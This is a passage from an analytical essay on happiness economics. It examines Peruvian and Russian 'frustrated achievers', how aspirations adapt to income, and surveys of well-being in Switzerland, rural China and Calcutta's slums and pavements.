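The differences by economic position were smaller. Among gainers in the poorest fifth of the 2000 panel, 36% were negative, compared with 51% in the middle fifth and between 43% and 45% in the other three. Graham and Pettinato concluded that frustration was greatest in the middle, where people were more likely than the very poor to compare themselves with the rich. With fewer than 60 gainers in the average fifth, the gap of six to eight points between the middle fifth and the three others is weak evidence. The low figure for the poorest is stronger evidence, but they too favored the answer "the same", which 41% of them chose, compared with 19% in the richest fifth. Only about 23% of the poorest gainers reported an improvement, a smaller share than among the richest.

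In Peru, frustrated achievers differed most clearly from other gainers in age. They were 56 on average and the others 49, while the two groups had almost the same education and expenditure. The average frustrated achiever was therefore comparing the present with his or her early or middle forties. In Russia, the chance of being frustrated rose with age until 54 and then fell.

In the 1999 pilot, frustrated gainers in the middle of the distribution had less schooling than contented ones. Graham and Pettinato suggested that the frustrated gainers saw the best opportunities going to people with qualifications they themselves would never have. This explanation was plausible, but it was based on 24 frustrated households, and the gap in schooling did not reappear in the larger survey of 2000.

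### The years before the records begin

In 2000, the Peruvian interviewers asked people to think back ten to fifteen years, to between 1985 and 1990. The expenditure records for the full panel began in 1991. The worst recession in the country's history came in between. Output fell by 25% from 1988 to 1990, and inflation reached 8,000% a year.

Household spending also fell. Glewwe and Hall (1994), in *Poverty, inequality, and living standards during unorthodox adjustment*, found that real consumption in Lima fell by more than half between 1985 and 1990, with an especially large drop among the poorest tenth. Escobal and Agüero (1996), in *Ajuste macroeconómico y distribución del ingreso en el Perú 1985-1994*, concluded that household spending across Peru fell substantially from 1985 to 1991, though by less than aggregate figures had suggested.

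A family might have spent 100 a month in 1986, 50 in 1991 and 80 in 2000, all in constant prices. Its recorded expenditure rose by 60% between 1991 and 2000, which makes it an achiever. If the mother says the family is worse off than it used to be, she becomes a frustrated achiever. But she is right if she is thinking of 1986, because the family now spends a fifth less than it did then. If she thought of 1990 instead, she could just as truthfully say that things had improved.

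The question and the records measured different changes, which could explain why nearly half the panel answered negatively in a decade of recovery. It could also explain why the gains since 1991 predicted so little, since some of the largest may have gone to households that had lost the most beforehand. Some of the people who seemed frustrated may have been reporting their situation accurately.

The pilot provides a partial check, because its interviewers asked the same kind of question in 1998 and Graham and Pettinato compared the answers with income changes from 1985 to 1997. The timing of the answers and the income data matches more closely here, yet 64% of the households whose income had at least doubled still answered negatively, the same share as among the households that had lost the most income. Households whose income had barely changed were the least negative. This suggests the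 missing years are not the whole explanation.

The check also has weaknesses. Only households in Lima had records going back to 1985, but 40 of the 152 pilot households were rural, so the comparison either omitted those households or started later for them. According to the paper, 61% of the pilot households had gained at least 30% over the period. If Lima's consumption had halved by 1990, a typical household would have needed to multiply its spending by about 2.6 over the next seven years to gain 30% overall. Some households certainly did well in the recovery, but it is hard to believe that most did this well. Converting figures across years of hyperinflation is also likely to introduce large errors.

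The mismatch is smaller in Russia. Respondents in 1998 compared the present with about 1993, two years before the income records started. Any household that became poorer in those two years and only partly recovered afterwards could also have been right to answer negatively.

### Memory and the mood of the moment

Even with matching dates, few people can reliably recall what their household lived on ten or fifteen years ago, and it is harder still for the self-employed, who have no regular wage to remember. Graham and Pettinato acknowledge this and contrast it with the answers about housing. In 2000, 44% of the Peruvian households said their housing had improved and 14% said it had deteriorated. A second room or a concrete floor is easier to remember than a budget. But the two sets of answers need not conflict, since a family can build a room while its income is falling.

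People who can't remember how they felt in the past may fall back on how they feel now, as respondents did when they recalled their past satisfaction in Prati and Senik's study. The mood in Peru worsened sharply in the years before the pilot. In a poll that Graham and Pettinato cite, the share of households reporting that their economic situation had improved fell from 31% in May 1995 to 10% in May 1998, while the share reporting that it had deteriorated rose from 22% to 47%. Real incomes changed much less. Support for President Alberto Fujimori was also declining.

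The repeat interviews of 1999 provide a more direct test, because the researchers sorted people by the same expenditure records in both years. Among gainers in the poorest two-fifths, the negative share fell from 71% to 43%. Among gainers in the third and fourth fifths, it rose from 59% to 71%, a change of only four households. Some change would be expected, since the pilot used an index of five questions, one of which was about satisfaction with the present standard of living. Even so, a measure of progress since the 1980s should not change this much between one May and the next.

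Graham and Pettinato partly attribute the better results in 2000, when the share of negative responses in the whole sample was 45%, down from 58%, to memory. They also suggest that a gain makes a stronger impression when it takes six years than when it takes twelve. Both explanations are reasonable, but the change from a five-question index to a single question, and from about 150 households to 500, may also account for some of the difference.

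### Errors in the records

The incomes recorded for households can also be wrong. For example, a Russian family might actually have an income of 100 in both 1995 and 1998, but report 70 in the first interview because it forgets some earnings, and 130 in the second because it reports an unusually good month. Its income would appear to have risen by 86%. If the family then said, correctly, that it had made no progress, or perhaps that life had become harder, the researcher would mistake an error in the income data for a gap between the family's progress and its perception of that progress.

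Errors of this kind distort measures of change more than measures of level. A household's true position in one year usually resembles its position in another, so subtracting one year from the other removes most of the real variation between households but keeps the errors from both years. Suppose that four-fifths of the variation in each year is real and one-fifth is error, that the true figures for the two years have a correlation of 0.75, and that the errors are independent. Half of the variation in measured change is then error. This may be one reason why the level of expenditure predicted answers in Peru while the change since 1991 did not.

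The Russian figures look particularly vulnerable to measurement error. Only 40% of households in the top fifth in 1995 were still there three years later, and 9% had fallen to the bottom fifth. Graham and Pettinato cite American evidence that about half the families in the top fifth were still there after ten years. Russia was going through an upheaval, and much of this movement was undoubtedly real. But many Russians lived partly by barter or on what they grew, or received their wages late or in goods, and interviewers can easily misrecord such income. The Peruvian records are probably more reliable because they measure household expenditure, which usually varies less than income.

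Mistakes about income would weaken any true relationship between progress and the answers, but they don't make people pessimistic, so they can't explain why the answers were so negative on the whole. The explanation has to be the recession, the national mood or something in how people judge their lives.

### Neighbours, insecurity and restlessness

Graham and Pettinato give most weight to comparison with others. A family that moves up stops comparing itself with its old neighbours and starts comparing itself with people who are richer still, perhaps including those it sees on television. In a very unequal country, the family may never catch up with these people, however much it gains. Hirschman's tunnel effect is also relevant, since people who saw others advance may have expected more for themselves than they received.

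The Peruvian survey asked respondents how they had fared over the past ten years compared with others in their community and in their country.

| | Worse | Same | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compared with the community** | | | |
| Frustrated achievers | 23.4% | 61.7% | 14.8% |
| Other gainers | 8.1% | 55.0% | 36.9% |
| **Compared with the country** | | | |
| Frustrated achievers | 33.6% | 57.0% | 9.4% |
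| Other gainers | 13.8% | 66.3% | 20.0% |

The frustrated achievers were more likely to feel that they had fallen behind others, especially the country as a whole, which is the survey's best evidence that reference groups matter. Yet two-thirds did not think they had done worse than other Peruvians, and more than three-quarters did not think they had done worse than their neighbours. Most said they had fared about the same as everyone else but were worse off than before, as people would if they remembered a recession that had hurt the whole country.

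The survey shows no sign that gainers in particular had begun to compare themselves with richer people. The gap between how people compared themselves with their community and with their country was almost the same for gainers as for the whole sample. However, "others in the country" may be too broad a group to test the comparison theory. A shopkeeper may compare himself with the owner of the new supermarket, and the survey did not ask about such comparisons.

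These answers are also hard to explain by aspirations. If a woman's income has doubled and she now wants three times as much, Easterlin's theory explains why she might be no more satisfied than before, but not why she would say that her economic situation has become worse, since she can still know that she has more. The explanation works only if respondents treat a question about their past circumstances as a question about how they feel. Some probably do, but Graham and Pettinato had no way to tell how many.

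Russia gives a reason for doubt from the other direction, because expectations there fell as poverty spread. Graham and Pettinato cite research by Branko Milanovic and Branko Jovanovic, who found that the income Russians considered the minimum for a family dropped between 1993 and 1996 to near the official minimum. These lower standards did not lead Russians to say that their situation had improved, and three-quarters of those who had lost income still said that it had worsened.

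Insecurity is a more plausible explanation in Russia than in Peru. Russians whose incomes fluctuated more were less happy, less positive about the past and less hopeful about the future than others with the same average income. Frustrated achievers had experienced more fluctuation than other gainers and worried more about losing their jobs. People plausibly take little comfort from a rise in income that may be gone next year. But errors in measuring a household's income also make it look unstable, so they could account for part of this result. In Peru, frustrated achievers had experienced less fluctuation than other gainers, and fluctuation had no clear effect on people's answers. This is evidence against personal insecurity as the explanation there, although a more general fear that the country's recovery would end could still have played a part.

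That leaves two of the three explanations Graham gave in 2011, temperament and the selection of restless people. Frustrated achievers in Peru scored lower than other gainers on nearly all the attitude questions, including those about their jobs, standard of living and future prospects. A gloomy temperament could explain this, but so could hardship that the expenditure records missed, such as debt or a sick child. The panel as a whole was not gloomy about everything, as 68% expected in 2000 that their children would live better than they did and only 14% expected them to live worse.

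In Peru, people whose incomes had risen were no more negative than the rest of the sample. One would expect them to be more negative if restless people were more likely to get ahead and remained restless afterwards. That theory could still be right if success cheered the restless up just enough to bring them level with everyone else, but nothing in the data requires such a coincidence. A proper test would need data on how people felt before their incomes rose, and the Peruvian interviewers began asking in 1998, after most of the gains had taken place. Graham and Pettinato accept that they can't say whether frustration came from success or was there beforehand.

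### Where the happy peasants come from

These results concern perceived progress, and a person can be disappointed with the past ten years but still satisfied with life. When interviewers in Peru asked respondents about their current standard of living, only 23% called it bad or very bad, about half the share who had said their situation had worsened. Another 19% called it good or very good, and 58% chose "regular", which in Spanish means roughly "so-so".

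In Russia, frustrated achievers were less satisfied with their lives than other people whose incomes had risen, averaging 1.82 compared with 2.45, where higher numbers mean greater satisfaction. But among 2,030 Russians, after allowing for age, sex, education and marriage, having twice the income went with about 41% higher odds of giving a more satisfied answer. Someone with a 30% chance of reaching a given level of satisfaction would have about a 38% chance with twice the income. Russians whose incomes had grown by a larger percentage also tended to be happier.

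The 2001 paper also does not establish Graham's later claim that most of the very poor were content. It documents the frustrated achievers in detail but has no table showing how many of the very poor reported high well-being. Graham presented the contentment of the very poor and the frustration of the achievers together, as the counterpart within countries of "unhappy growth", the lower satisfaction that some studies find in fast-growing economies. For both findings she cites *Happiness and hardship*, her 2002 book with Pettinato, which also drew on surveys from across Latin America.

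The claim that many poor people are happy is compatible with a link between income and happiness. If 55% of the poor and 75% of the rich call themselves happy, most of the poor are happy, but happiness is still more common among the rich. The claim also depends on which answers count as high satisfaction. In the 2000 Peruvian panel, 77% were content with their standard of living if "so-so" counts as contentment, and 19% if it does not. The paper does not give these figures separately for the poorest, and the question covered only standard of living, not life as a whole.

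Other results in the 2001 paper suggest that money does matter to the poor. Using a survey of 17 Latin American countries, Graham and Pettinato found that the relationship between happiness and an index of household possessions and living standards was about three times as strong among respondents whom the interviewers judged to be poor as among those they judged to be rich. Poor families might be fairly happy and still gain a good deal from additional possessions, such as a refrigerator.

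The Peruvian survey came close to measuring aspirations directly. Its last questions asked whether respondents had met the economic expectations they had ten years earlier, whether they were satisfied with their family's income and, if not, how much more would satisfy them. They also asked how much a family like theirs needed each month to live normally, and how much it would need to count as rich. If aspirations had risen with success, the households that gained most should have named larger sums than similar households that gained less. The 2001 paper prints the questions in its appendix but does not analyse the answers.

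## How aspirations adapt, in theory and measurement, 1998–2012

The Peruvian interviewers measured families' aspirations in money by asking how much more income would satisfy them. The answers are useful only with a theory of what makes aspirations rise and fall and how they affect satisfaction. Economists have developed two easily confused theories of how aspirations adapt. One describes how people revise their goals while making a decision, and the other explains why people do not become happier as their incomes grow over a lifetime. People could revise their goals as the first theory describes without becoming more or less satisfied.

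### Setting goals without a single measure of success

The decision theory is the older of the two. The German economists Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten published it in 1962, and Selten restated it in 1998 under the name aspiration adaptation theory. Economists usually assume that people can rank all their options on one scale of utility. In *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* (2011), Selten argues that nobody could do this consistently, because checking a large set of preferences for contradictions takes too much computation. He follows Herbert Simon, who argued from the 1950s on that people look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one.

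In Selten's theory, a person has several goals and no fixed rate for trading one for another. She sets a target for each goal and moves the targets in steps. If she can meet all her targets together, she raises the one that seems most urgent and checks again. If the higher target proves impossible, she tries the next most urgent. When she can't raise any, she stops and carries out her plan. If she can't meet her targets at first, she lowers one until she can, then looks for targets she can raise.

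Suppose Ines runs a bakery and cares about her weekly profit and how many afternoons she has free. Profit is the more urgent goal, and also the one she gives up first when she has to. She doesn't know in advance which combinations of the two are possible, but she can work out whether a particular one is.

| Targets Ines considers (profit, free afternoons) | Possible? | What she does |
|---|---|---|
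| 300 and 1 | Yes | Tries for more profit |
| 400 and 1 | Yes | Tries for more profit |
| 500 and 1 | Yes | Tries for more profit |
| 600 and 1 | No | Goes back to 500 and tries for another afternoon |
| 500 and 2 | Yes | Finds that 600 and 2 and 500 and 3 are both impossible, and stops |
| *A supermarket opens nearby* | | |
| 500 and 2 | No | Lowers her profit target |
| 400 and 2 | No | Lowers it again |
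| 300 and 2 | No | Lowers it again |
| 200 and 2 | Yes | Already knows that 300 is too much, so tries for another afternoon |
| 200 and 3 | Yes | Finds that 300 and 3 and 200 and 4 are both impossible, and stops |

Before the supermarket opened, Ines might have been able to earn 300 with four afternoons free, and might have preferred that to what she chose. She never considered it, because she stops at the first combination she can't improve.

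The theory explains her lower profit target but not how she feels about it. Her target is the amount she is now trying to earn, and she can lower it without wanting any less. She may be content with 200, or she may still want 500 and resent the supermarket. Elster's fox, by contrast, no longer wants the grapes.

Selten and his colleagues tested the theory in two computer experiments. In one, participants ran a monopoly for 50 periods, knowing roughly which variables affected which, but not by how much. In the other, they managed a financial institution that faced rare but severe crises. They could choose their own goals and targets, and in more than 90% of periods they chose several goals. As the theory predicted, they usually raised exactly one target when an improvement was possible, lowered exactly one when their targets were out of reach, and otherwise moved on to the next period. The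 predictions did well even after Selten allowed for how often they would come true by chance.

The software made this behaviour easier, though, by asking for targets and reporting whether they were feasible. Rosenfeld and Kraus gave people less guidance in *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories*, where computer science students wrote programs for tasks such as buying a television when each visit to another shop costs money. The best strategy was to buy as soon as a shop's price was 789 or less. The overwhelming majority of the more than one hundred programs instead used rules of thumb, many of which resembled parts of Selten's theory. Selten had called the theory "a useful point of departure for theory construction" that would probably need changes to fit behaviour.

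### Wants that grow with income

In *Income and Happiness*, Easterlin (2001) tried to explain several patterns in happiness surveys. At any one time, richer people are happier. In the United States in 1994, 44% of people in the highest income class called themselves very happy, compared with 16% in the lowest. But the average happiness of Americans born in the same decade stayed level across successive surveys, both while their incomes grew and when their incomes fell in retirement. Yet people tended to think they had been less happy five years earlier and would be happier five years later.

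In Easterlin's explanation, people start adult life with similar wants, so those who earn more come closer to satisfying them. As incomes rise, wants rise roughly in proportion, so satisfaction stays the same. He attributed the early similarity to the schools, television programmes and first jobs that young people share. Later, careers and neighbourhoods separate the educated from the rest, and each group's wants follow its own income. He took the steady happiness of retired people as a sign that wants also fall when income falls.

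People judge other times of life by the wants they have now, so they fail to foresee that their wants will rise with their income. A woman offered a better-paid job expects to be happier because she imagines having the new salary with her present wants. After a few years on that salary, she wants more and is about as satisfied as before. Psychologists call the satisfaction she expected "decision utility" and the satisfaction she gets "experienced utility".

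The same reasoning makes frustrated achievers even harder to explain. If people judge their old income by their new, higher aspirations, the past should look worse to them than it felt at the time, and they should overstate their progress rather than deny it.

Easterlin acknowledged that there was little systematic evidence on how wants change. He used a 1976 survey in which American high-school seniors said how important it was to them to own each of twelve goods, such as a house or a car. Those who planned to attend a four-year college and those who did not both named 4.5 goods on average, which supports his claim that people start out with similar wants. The evidence for later growth in wants is weaker. In surveys from 1978 and 1994, adults said which of ten goods belonged to the good life. The correlation between income and the number of goods people wanted rose from −0.01 to 0.08 in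 the younger of the two generations he followed, and from 0.05 to 0.14 in the older. Both changes are in the direction he predicted, but even in 1994 income accounted for no more than 2% of the variation in wants.

The older generation also raises a problem for the theory. Its better-educated members wanted 1.3 more goods in 1994 than in 1978 but owned only 1.0 more, while the less educated wanted 0.9 more and owned 0.4 more. If satisfaction depends on how far people fall short of what they want, this generation should have become less happy, but Easterlin found no such trend. Perhaps a count of goods is too crude a measure, since someone who once wanted a cabin and now wants a villa is counted as wanting one holiday home both times.

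### An equation for satisfaction

Easterlin presented his theory as a diagram. An equation makes it easier to see how much aspirations must rise to cancel the benefit of a higher income:

*S = s₀ + β* ln(income) *− γ* ln(aspiration)

*S* is life satisfaction, *β* and *γ* are the weights on income and aspiration, and *s₀* covers everything else that affects satisfaction. The natural logarithm, ln, means that equal percentage changes have equal effects, so a rise from 100 to 200 counts as much as a rise from 1,000 to 2,000.

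Suppose *β* is 1 and *γ* is 0.6. A contractor in the city has an income of 300 and regards 600 as enough. A farmer has an income of 100 and regards 80 as enough. They are otherwise alike.

| | Income | Aspiration | Income term | Aspiration term | Score above *s₀* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 300 | 600 | 5.70 | −3.84 | 1.87 |
| Farmer | 100 | 80 | 4.61 | −2.63 | 1.98 |

The contractor scores 0.11 lower despite having three times the income, but this result requires a very large difference in aspirations. If his aspiration were below about 500, he would be the more satisfied of the two, though still far short of his goal.

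If either man's income doubles while his aspiration stays the same, his score rises by 0.69. Once his aspiration has doubled too, the gain shrinks to 0.28. Halving his aspiration adds 0.42, as much as a 52% increase in income, so a person or machine tasked with raising *S* could do it by lowering aspirations instead of raising incomes.

Aspirations in turn depend on a person's own income and on the income of the reference group:

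ln(aspiration) *= a₀ + c* ln(own income) *+ d* ln(reference-group income)

If *c* is 0.4, people with 10% more income have aspirations about 4% higher. When only one person's income rises, their aspirations rise through *c* alone. When everyone's income rises by the same percentage, aspirations rise through both *c* and *d*, so economic growth adds less to satisfaction than a raise of the same size for one person.

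The treadmill is complete if *γ*(*c + d*) equals *β*. Aspirations that keep pace with income therefore hold satisfaction constant only if they also carry as much weight as income does. With the invented weights, doubling everyone's income would leave satisfaction unchanged only if aspirations more than tripled. Easterlin's claim that proportional growth in wants cancels the benefit of income holds only if *β* and *γ* are roughly equal, which surveys can test.

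### The Swiss test, 1992–1994

Alois Stutzer, then an economist at the University of Zurich, carried out the test in *The Role of Income Aspirations in Individual Happiness* (2003). He used interviews with more than 6,000 Swiss residents from a 1992–1994 study of poverty. He had all the information he needed for 4,462 of them, including life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10.

He measured aspirations in two ways. Respondents named the monthly income that would be "sufficient" for their household in its circumstances, and the absolute minimum it would need to make ends meet without debt, even if it cut its needs as far as possible. On average, they considered 4,422 francs sufficient and 3,966 the minimum, while the average household received 5,653.

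These averages are odd if the answers represent aspirations. In Easterlin's theory, people want more than they have, but the average Swiss household had over a quarter more than it called sufficient. Stutzer concedes that the questions may not capture aspirations, but argues that this doesn't matter as long as people with higher aspirations also name higher amounts. That is a fair defence of his conclusions about direction, but the answers still can't be used to work out how many Swiss fell short of what they wanted, or by how much.

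When Stutzer left aspirations out of the calculation, people with twice the income were 0.19 points more satisfied, after allowing for age, health, education, work and family. When he included aspirations and held them constant, doubling income raised satisfaction by 0.30 points (*β* = 0.43). Doubling the income that a person called sufficient lowered satisfaction by 0.27 points (*γ* = 0.38), and doubling the minimum lowered it by 0.22.

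The two weights differed by only 0.04, and Stutzer could not rule out that they were equal, in which case satisfaction would depend only on the ratio of income to aspiration. But the margin of error for the difference ran from about −0.12 to 0.20. At the upper end, nearly half of income's effect would have nothing to do with aspirations.

Aspirations had a small influence on satisfaction compared with other factors. Unemployed people scored 1.5 points lower on satisfaction than employed people with the same income and aspirations, and people with a serious illness or disability scored 0.8 points lower. The other factors together explained 10.9% of the variation in satisfaction, and adding aspirations raised this to 11.3%.

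### Neighbours and unhappy people

People with 10% more income considered an amount about 4% higher to be sufficient. In a later Swiss survey, people with 10% more income in the previous year gave a minimum income that was 4.5% higher. Based on the first figure, higher aspirations cancel a little under 40% of what an individual gains from a higher income. Stutzer mentions older Dutch and Belgian research that puts the loss at about 60%, but it measures how people rate amounts of income rather than how satisfied they are with their lives.

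Among people with the same income, those in municipalities where the average income was 10% higher also named a sufficient income 1.9% higher. If this effect and the effect of a person's own income both apply when a whole town grows richer, rising aspirations cancel slightly more than half of the gain in happiness. Doubling everyone's income would still add about 0.14 points. The Swiss results therefore support Easterlin's mechanism, but the effects are too small to explain why happiness would stay constant. The estimates could be too low, since people may also compare themselves with colleagues, relatives or television characters who live elsewhere.

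Residents of rich municipalities might name higher amounts because rents and services cost more there. Stutzer reasoned that high prices affect everyone, while comparison should mainly affect people who know their neighbours. In a municipality 10% richer than average, people without contact with neighbours named amounts 1.2% higher, and people with contact named amounts 2.3% higher. He attributed the 1.1-percentage-point difference to comparison. The difference was only borderline statistically significant, but it was clearer when he used the share of rich taxpayers instead of average income. People who know their neighbours may also be more likely to own a house or have children at the local school, which can both be expensive in a rich town, so higher costs could also explain some of the difference.

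The link between aspirations and satisfaction might also run the other way, because miserable people may think they need more money to feel better. When Stutzer removed the 137 people who rated their satisfaction below 5, the estimated effect of aspirations fell by about two-fifths but did not disappear. Removing people on the basis of their satisfaction would shrink the estimate somewhat in any case, so this check suggests that misery is not the whole explanation.

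Stutzer then tried a stricter method. If the incomes of a person's neighbours affect her satisfaction only by changing her aspirations, a researcher can look at just the differences in aspirations that those incomes cause, which her own unhappiness can't have produced. Economists call such an outside influence an "instrument". With this method, the estimated effect of aspirations was three to four times larger than before, but too imprecise to rule out zero. Stutzer obtained a precise estimate only by assuming that satisfaction depends only on the ratio of aspiration to income, which let him use household income as a second instrument. This assumes part of what he wanted to prove. Neighbours' incomes may not be a valid instrument either, because living in a rich town can affect satisfaction directly, for example by giving people pleasant parks or annoying them with displays of wealth.

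### Aspirations and the contented poor

Stutzer thought his results made the contented poor less puzzling, since a person with little money and low aspirations can be highly satisfied. That is true of some individuals, but his figures imply that poor people are, on average, further from having enough than rich people are. If people with 10% less income name a sufficient amount only 4% lower, aspirations fall more slowly than income.

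A household with half the Swiss average income would have about 2,830 francs a month and would consider about 3,310 sufficient. It would be nearly 500 francs short, whereas the average household has about 1,200 more than it considers sufficient. Stutzer also explains the greater satisfaction of the rich this way. In terms of the equation, a happy peasant has unusually low aspirations even for someone with a low income.

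Aspirations also seem slower to fall than to rise. Among people with the same present income, the amount considered sufficient was about 13% higher for those who had been much better off in the past than for those whose finances had not changed. It was only 4% lower for those who had been much worse off, a difference that could be due to chance. Aspirations had thus adjusted almost fully to gains but much less to losses. A family that loses its land this year is therefore unlikely to be content next year. Adaptation explains the contentment of people who have been poor all their lives better than it explains contentment among the newly poor.

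The evidence on this point is mixed. As poverty spread in Russia in the 1990s, people's standards fell within a few years. Perhaps standards fall faster when a whole society becomes poorer and a family can see its neighbours giving things up too.

### Rural China, 2002

Swiss residents were among the richest people in the world. In *Income, Aspirations and the Hedonic Treadmill in a Poor Society*, John Knight and Ramani Gunatilaka (2009) repeated the test in a much poorer place, using a survey of roughly 9,500 rural households in 22 Chinese provinces. The interviewers usually spoke to the head of the household, and most of the answers concern 2002.

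Of the poorest fifth of villagers, 47% said they were happy or very happy, 36% said "so-so" and 17% said they were unhappy. Among the richest fifth, 75% were happy or very happy. Only 26% of the poorest fifth were satisfied with their income, and 51% were dissatisfied. Many poor villagers liked their lives but still thought they had too little money.

The survey included a question about the minimum income the household needed for a year. The average answer was about 6,000 yuan, compared with an average household income of about 9,700. Knight and Gunatilaka treated the answer as a measure of aspiration and estimated the same equation as Stutzer. They corrected incomes for regional price differences.

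| | Switzerland | Rural China |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction scale | 1 to 10 | 0 to 4 |
| Measure of aspiration | "Sufficient" income | Minimum income needed |
| Weight of income, ignoring aspirations | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Weight of income, aspirations held constant | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Weight of aspiration | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Rise in aspiration with 10% more income | 4% | 2%, or 5–6% after correction |

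The weights are not directly comparable because the scales differ. It is fairer to compare them in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers are spread. One standard deviation was 1.69 in Switzerland and 0.88 in China. With aspirations held constant, doubling income raised satisfaction by almost the same amount in both countries, between 0.17 and 0.19 standard deviations. Doubling aspirations lowered it by 0.16 in Switzerland but only 0.06 in China. Either aspirations mattered less to Chinese villagers, or a question about bare minimum needs did not measure them well.

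The last row corrects for errors in the income data and for any influence of aspirations on income. Knight and Gunatilaka used a father's education, the household's productive assets and the respondent's sex as instruments for income, and the link between income and the stated minimum became much stronger. They had expected the correction to weaken it, because ambitious people probably both earn more and want more. They suggest that errors in recorded income had hidden part of the true relationship. An educated father may also give his children higher aspirations whatever they go on to earn, which would make his education a poor instrument.

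Even at the highest estimate, with needs rising by 6% for every 10% rise in income, the higher needs cancel only about a fifth of the gain in satisfaction. Knight and Gunatilaka therefore describe the treadmill as partial. They also admit that the effect of aspirations on satisfaction may not be causal. When they used instruments for both income and aspirations, the effect of aspirations was still negative but not statistically significant for satisfaction with either life or income.

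Comparisons within the village had a much larger effect. People who thought their income was much below the village average scored 0.80 lower on the five-step scale than people with the same income and stated needs who thought theirs was average. Over two-thirds of respondents compared themselves mainly with others in their own village. Those who compared themselves mainly with people outside it named a minimum about 10% higher. Knight and Gunatilaka later studied rural people who had moved to Chinese cities.

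Villagers who expected a big rise in income over the next five years were also 0.19 points more satisfied than those who expected no change. This fits Hirschman's tunnel analogy, in which a driver stuck in traffic feels better when he expects to move soon. But each respondent gave all these answers in one interview, and a cheerful person may rate her life, rank and prospects highly just because she is cheerful. Knight and Gunatilaka controlled for whether respondents were in a good mood that day, which removes only part of the problem.

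### What a minimum income measures

Neither survey shows whether people who name a high minimum have high aspirations or just high costs. Suppose two families in the same village each have 10,000 yuan a year and want the same modest way of life, but one has a grandmother who needs medicine costing 2,000 yuan. That family will name a higher minimum and will probably be less satisfied. A researcher who calls the minimum an aspiration would conclude that wanting more had made the family unhappy, even though both families want the same things.

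Knight and Gunatilaka propose a way to tell whether the stated minimum measures need or aspiration. If it depended only on things like household size and the ages of household members, it would measure need. Because it also rises with income and with the incomes of comparable people, they treat it as an aspiration. Their results show that it reflects both. Households named higher minimums if they had more members or lived in the mountains, and lower ones if the respondent was in good health. They also named lower minimums if they had savings or were satisfied with the village clinic, perhaps because they had less to fear from a bad year.

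A link with income does not settle the matter either. Higher earners take on rent, loans and school fees that they can't easily drop, and relatives may expect more help from them. The Swiss who had been better off in the past might have named high amounts because they still had the same mortgage. Sen's argument about the cost of appearing in public without shame makes needs and aspirations even harder to separate. If everyone else in the village buys a phone and officials start to announce meetings by text message, a phone becomes a necessity. In the Chinese survey, households with a phone did name a minimum about 12% higher.

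A ministry that wants to raise satisfaction might succeed with a campaign for simpler living if the answers measure aspirations. If they measure costs, the campaign would leave the grandmother without her medicine, and cheaper medicine would do more for the family's satisfaction. Neither survey can separate the two, because neither includes a change that affected what people wanted without affecting their expenses.

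### Gains that fade and losses that last

Stutzer, like Knight and Gunatilaka, compared different people at one time, so the results may partly reflect differences in character. A panel follows the same people over time and shows how each person's satisfaction changes after a raise or a pay cut. Tania Burchardt used ten years of a British panel to study satisfaction with income. As Knight and Gunatilaka describe her results, people whose incomes had fallen were less satisfied than others with the same current income. In the long term, people whose incomes had risen were no more satisfied than people who had had the same income all along. This matches the Swiss finding that aspirations adjust more readily to gains than to losses.

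According to Stutzer, Ada Ferrer-i-Carbonell found that people in Germany were less satisfied with life when the income of others of similar age and education was higher. Using German panel data, Rafael Di Tella and co-authors (2010) found clear signs that the satisfaction from a higher income fades over the following years, but no clear sign that the satisfaction from higher status does. If this is right, a frustrated achiever may have gained income, which raises satisfaction only for a time, without gaining the status that would have raised it lastingly.

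Fading satisfaction does not prove that aspirations have risen, because hedonic adaptation alone could produce it. Easterlin recognises the distinction in a footnote and supposes that hedonic adaptation and rising aspirations usually occur together, as when a player who gets better at throwing rings over a peg moves further back. The German researchers inferred adaptation from satisfaction alone. The distinction matters because if a woman has merely got used to her salary, persuading her to want less will not restore her pleasure in it.

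## Wider tests among the poor and the upwardly mobile, 2001–2026

If aspirations adapt only partly, as the Swiss and Chinese surveys suggest, poor people should usually be less satisfied than richer people, and most people who gain income should become at least slightly more satisfied. Happy peasants and frustrated achievers would then be exceptions that need further explanation. Since 2001, researchers have looked for contented poor people in Indian slums, remote villages and Afghanistan, and for discontented achievers in fast-growing countries and among migrants.

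### Slums and pavements in India

The psychologists Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener interviewed 83 poor people in Calcutta, now Kolkata, for *Making the Best of a Bad Situation* (2001). They included people living in slum housing, sex workers in brothels and people sleeping on the streets. On average, they rated their lives overall slightly below the middle of the scale. The blog post *Would you be happier homeless in Fresno, California or homeless in Calcutta* (2012), quoting the book *Authentic Happiness*, gives their average as 1.93 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.43 for students at Calcutta University.

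The same people were more satisfied with the parts of their lives than with the whole. They averaged 2.55 for food, 2.50 for family and 2.40 for friends. Even income, which they rated lowest, averaged 2.12. Perhaps money counted for more when they judged their lives as a whole, or the list of parts left out what troubled them most, such as the future. Researchers who asked only about food and family would have counted many more happy peasants than those who asked about life as a whole.

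Among the poor, people in slum housing were almost as satisfied as the students, while those in the brothels and on the streets were less satisfied. These averages are imprecise, though, because they come from only 83 people divided into three groups.

*The Subjective Well-Being of the Homeless, and Lessons for Happiness* (Biswas-Diener and Diener, 2006) compared 67 people living on Calcutta's pavements with 78 homeless people in Fresno, California, and 41 in Dignity Village, a self-governing tent camp in Portland, Oregon. Respondents rated their agreement with five statements about their lives. The Calcutta average was positive and both American averages were slightly negative, although homeless people in Fresno could get free meals, blankets and dental care.

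The pavement dwellers and the Americans differed in much more than income, so the comparison does not show that only the pavement dwellers had adapted to poverty. Most of the people in Fresno had histories of abuse, drug use and arrest, and they often complained that they could not trust one another. Some of the pavement dwellers lived with their families. Satisfaction with social life varied more between the groups than satisfaction with anything else, so social relationships may explain the result better than low expectations. In *It's Bliss In Belgachia*, a magazine article about the Calcutta research, Biswas-Diener also emphasises relationships and says that the findings do not fully support romantic ideas about the "noble poor".

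Later interviews in Indian slums used other questions and got different answers.

| People interviewed | Question | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 83 people in Calcutta's slums, brothels and streets | Life satisfaction, 1–3 | 1.93 |
| 67 pavement dwellers in Calcutta | Five statements, each 1–7 | Above neutral |
| 164 slum residents in Calcutta, 2019 | Ladder, converted to 0–10 | 4.27 |
| 406 slum residents in Gorakhpur, 2023–24 | Five statements, total of 5–35 | 25.31 |

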